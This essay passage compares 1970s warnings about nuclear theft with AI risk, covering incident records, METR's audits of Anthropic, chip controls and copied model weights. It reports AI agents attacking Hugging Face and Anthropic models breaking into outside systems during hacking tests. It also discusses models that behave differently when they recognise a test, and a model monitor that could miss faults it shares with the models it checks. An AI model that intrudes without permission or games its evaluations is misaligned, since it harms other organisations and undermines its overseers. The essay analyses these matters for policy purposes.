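### The part played by incidents

People who warned of nuclear theft could not point to any case of terrorists stealing bomb material. Some of the shocking events that strengthened their case, such as the Munich attack, happened outside the nuclear industry.

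AI has a better record to study, because small versions of the feared event have already happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal by means that nobody had intended, which is roughly what Wiener had worried about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its own models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad behaviour than the attack on Hugging Face, but better evidence of careless testing.

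The way Anthropic found these cases recalls the trouble with material accounts. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth only in August, while gathering records to share with outside evaluators. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

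That is far better than NUMEC's books, because the transcripts record what happened and investigators can go back to them. But for the final check, Anthropic relied on its own AI model, Claude, to read the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. It had little choice, because a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 380 working years. Still, Claude was looking for misconduct by Anthropic's own models, and it could have missed a fault that it shared with them.

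Jenkins doubted that small nuclear incidents would lead to large ones, because terrorists would have to decide to go much further. Amodei's argument about AI does not require anyone to make that decision. If a model's abilities grow while its faults stay the same, the same mistake does more damage. His assumption that the faults will stay the same is the weak point, since companies are also trying to fix them. If his forecast is about when something will happen, and not just what might become possible, people will at least be able to judge it by September 2027.

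### Audits by right and audits by invitation

For the audit of 1973, Congress's auditors inspected nuclear plants in person, and the AEC had the power to act on what they found.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the nearest equivalent in AI to the auditors of 1972. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, whereas the 1972 auditors visited the plants. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

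The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards were strong. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR saw much more of the evidence in its next two reviews. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence was missing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 had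 been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

Secrecy also kept the nuclear auditors from naming the plants, but readers could still learn about the broken locks and the unanswered alarm and judge how serious they were. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, just as Taylor's readers had to trust him about the bomb.

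The larger difference is that Congress's auditors did not need the companies' goodwill, whereas METR got its access because Anthropic chose to give it. A company with more to hide could refuse. Amodei's proposed law would remove that choice, which is one reason to take the proposal seriously whatever one thinks of his forecasts.

### Chips, copies and conduct

Terrorists could not produce their own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the reformers of the 1970s had the clear task of keeping these materials locked up. If they succeeded, they would not have to settle questions about terrorists' skills or aims.

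The closest equivalent to bomb material in AI is the advanced chips used to train large models. They are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and Hatz reviews several proposals to control them the way governments control bomb material. European and Californian law already uses the amount of computation that went into a model to determine which developers face the strictest duties, much as the AEC's rules applied above a certain weight of plutonium.

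The American government also restricts who can buy these chips, but mostly because of China. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips for data centres in five countries, to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there. Carter's decision on plutonium was likewise aimed mainly at other governments, though it also reduced the danger from terrorists. Chip controls might similarly slow the most dangerous AI projects abroad, but they do nothing about a dangerous model trained in California.

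The bottleneck also becomes much less useful once a model exists. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips, but they concede, in a work that Hatz cites, that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

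The inventories that nuclear plants relied on would not detect the copying of an AI model. Stolen uranium leaves a plant with less material, which a careful enough inventory can in principle reveal, but the owner of a copied model still has the original, so the equivalent of material unaccounted for is zero. Police recovered the uranium that the engineer at Luch had taken, whereas nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a file. Prevention therefore matters even more for software than Willrich and Taylor thought it did for plutonium.

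The other main difference is that plutonium does nothing by itself. Every scenario of the 1970s needed a person with a motive, which is why Jenkins's work mattered so much. His kind of research still applies to the misuse of AI by people, which the warnings about AI also cover. But Wiener, Good and Bostrom were mainly concerned with the harm a machine might do without anyone intending it. Studying terrorists can't show how likely that is, and fences and guards were not designed to prevent it. An AI company has to guard against outsiders and dishonest employees, as a nuclear plant does, but it also has to consider that the model it is protecting may act against the company's wishes.

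AI researchers can test a model thousands of times and change it if they dislike the results, which nobody could do with terrorists. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in normal use, so good results are not conclusive.

### The case against the comparison

Hatz lists critics' main objections to nuclear analogies: AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, progress is fast and unpredictable, and people disagree about what the risks are. The last objection is especially strong against a comparison with nuclear theft. Willrich and Taylor warned of a specific event, and everyone would know if it happened. "AI risk" can mean anything from a computer break-in to human extinction, and evidence for one may provide little support for another. In 2016, Eden found the same confusion over the word "singularity", which people used both for a catastrophe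 and for a future in which technology frees humanity from disease and ageing.

The stakes also differ, because some people who warn about AI fear that it could kill everyone. A crude nuclear bomb in a city might have killed hundreds of thousands of people, but the survivors could have tightened security afterwards.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make bold proposals respectable, and even finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something. This is a fair defence of reading history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since a good fit and a bad fit both count as successes. An analogy can also make a bad proposal respectable to an audience, just as it can a good one.

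A single case also cannot support much of a forecast. Suppose that someone considers every share of such alarms coming true, from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely. That person should put the chance that the next alarm comes true at one in two. After learning of one alarm that did not come true, they should lower the estimate to one in three. This small change assumes that the two alarms are of the same kind and that the alarm about theft was mistaken. Better security and the failure of the plutonium industry may instead have helped to prevent an attack.

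Hindsight causes more trouble, because people choose their examples after they know how each warning turned out. Someone who wants to calm fears of AI can cite nuclear theft, since the predicted explosion hasn't happened in half a century. The physicist Leó Szilárd, who worried about atomic bombs before anyone had built one and was right, is a better example for someone who wants to raise those fears. If there were 20 comparable warnings in the last century and four came true, the first person could accurately cite 16 examples and the second could cite four.

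The list of AI warnings has the same fault. Wiener and Good look far-sighted because computers became powerful, and people have mostly forgotten the predictions that failed. In 1964, between Wiener's article and Good's, a group of prominent Americans sent President Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", which warned that automation was about to break the link between jobs and income. The United States went on to add tens of millions of jobs, and the memorandum seldom appears in histories of AI risk.

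A fairer test would choose cases by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. For example, one could list every new technology whose dangers Congress held a hearing on in the 1970s, record what the witnesses predicted and by when, and only then look up what happened.
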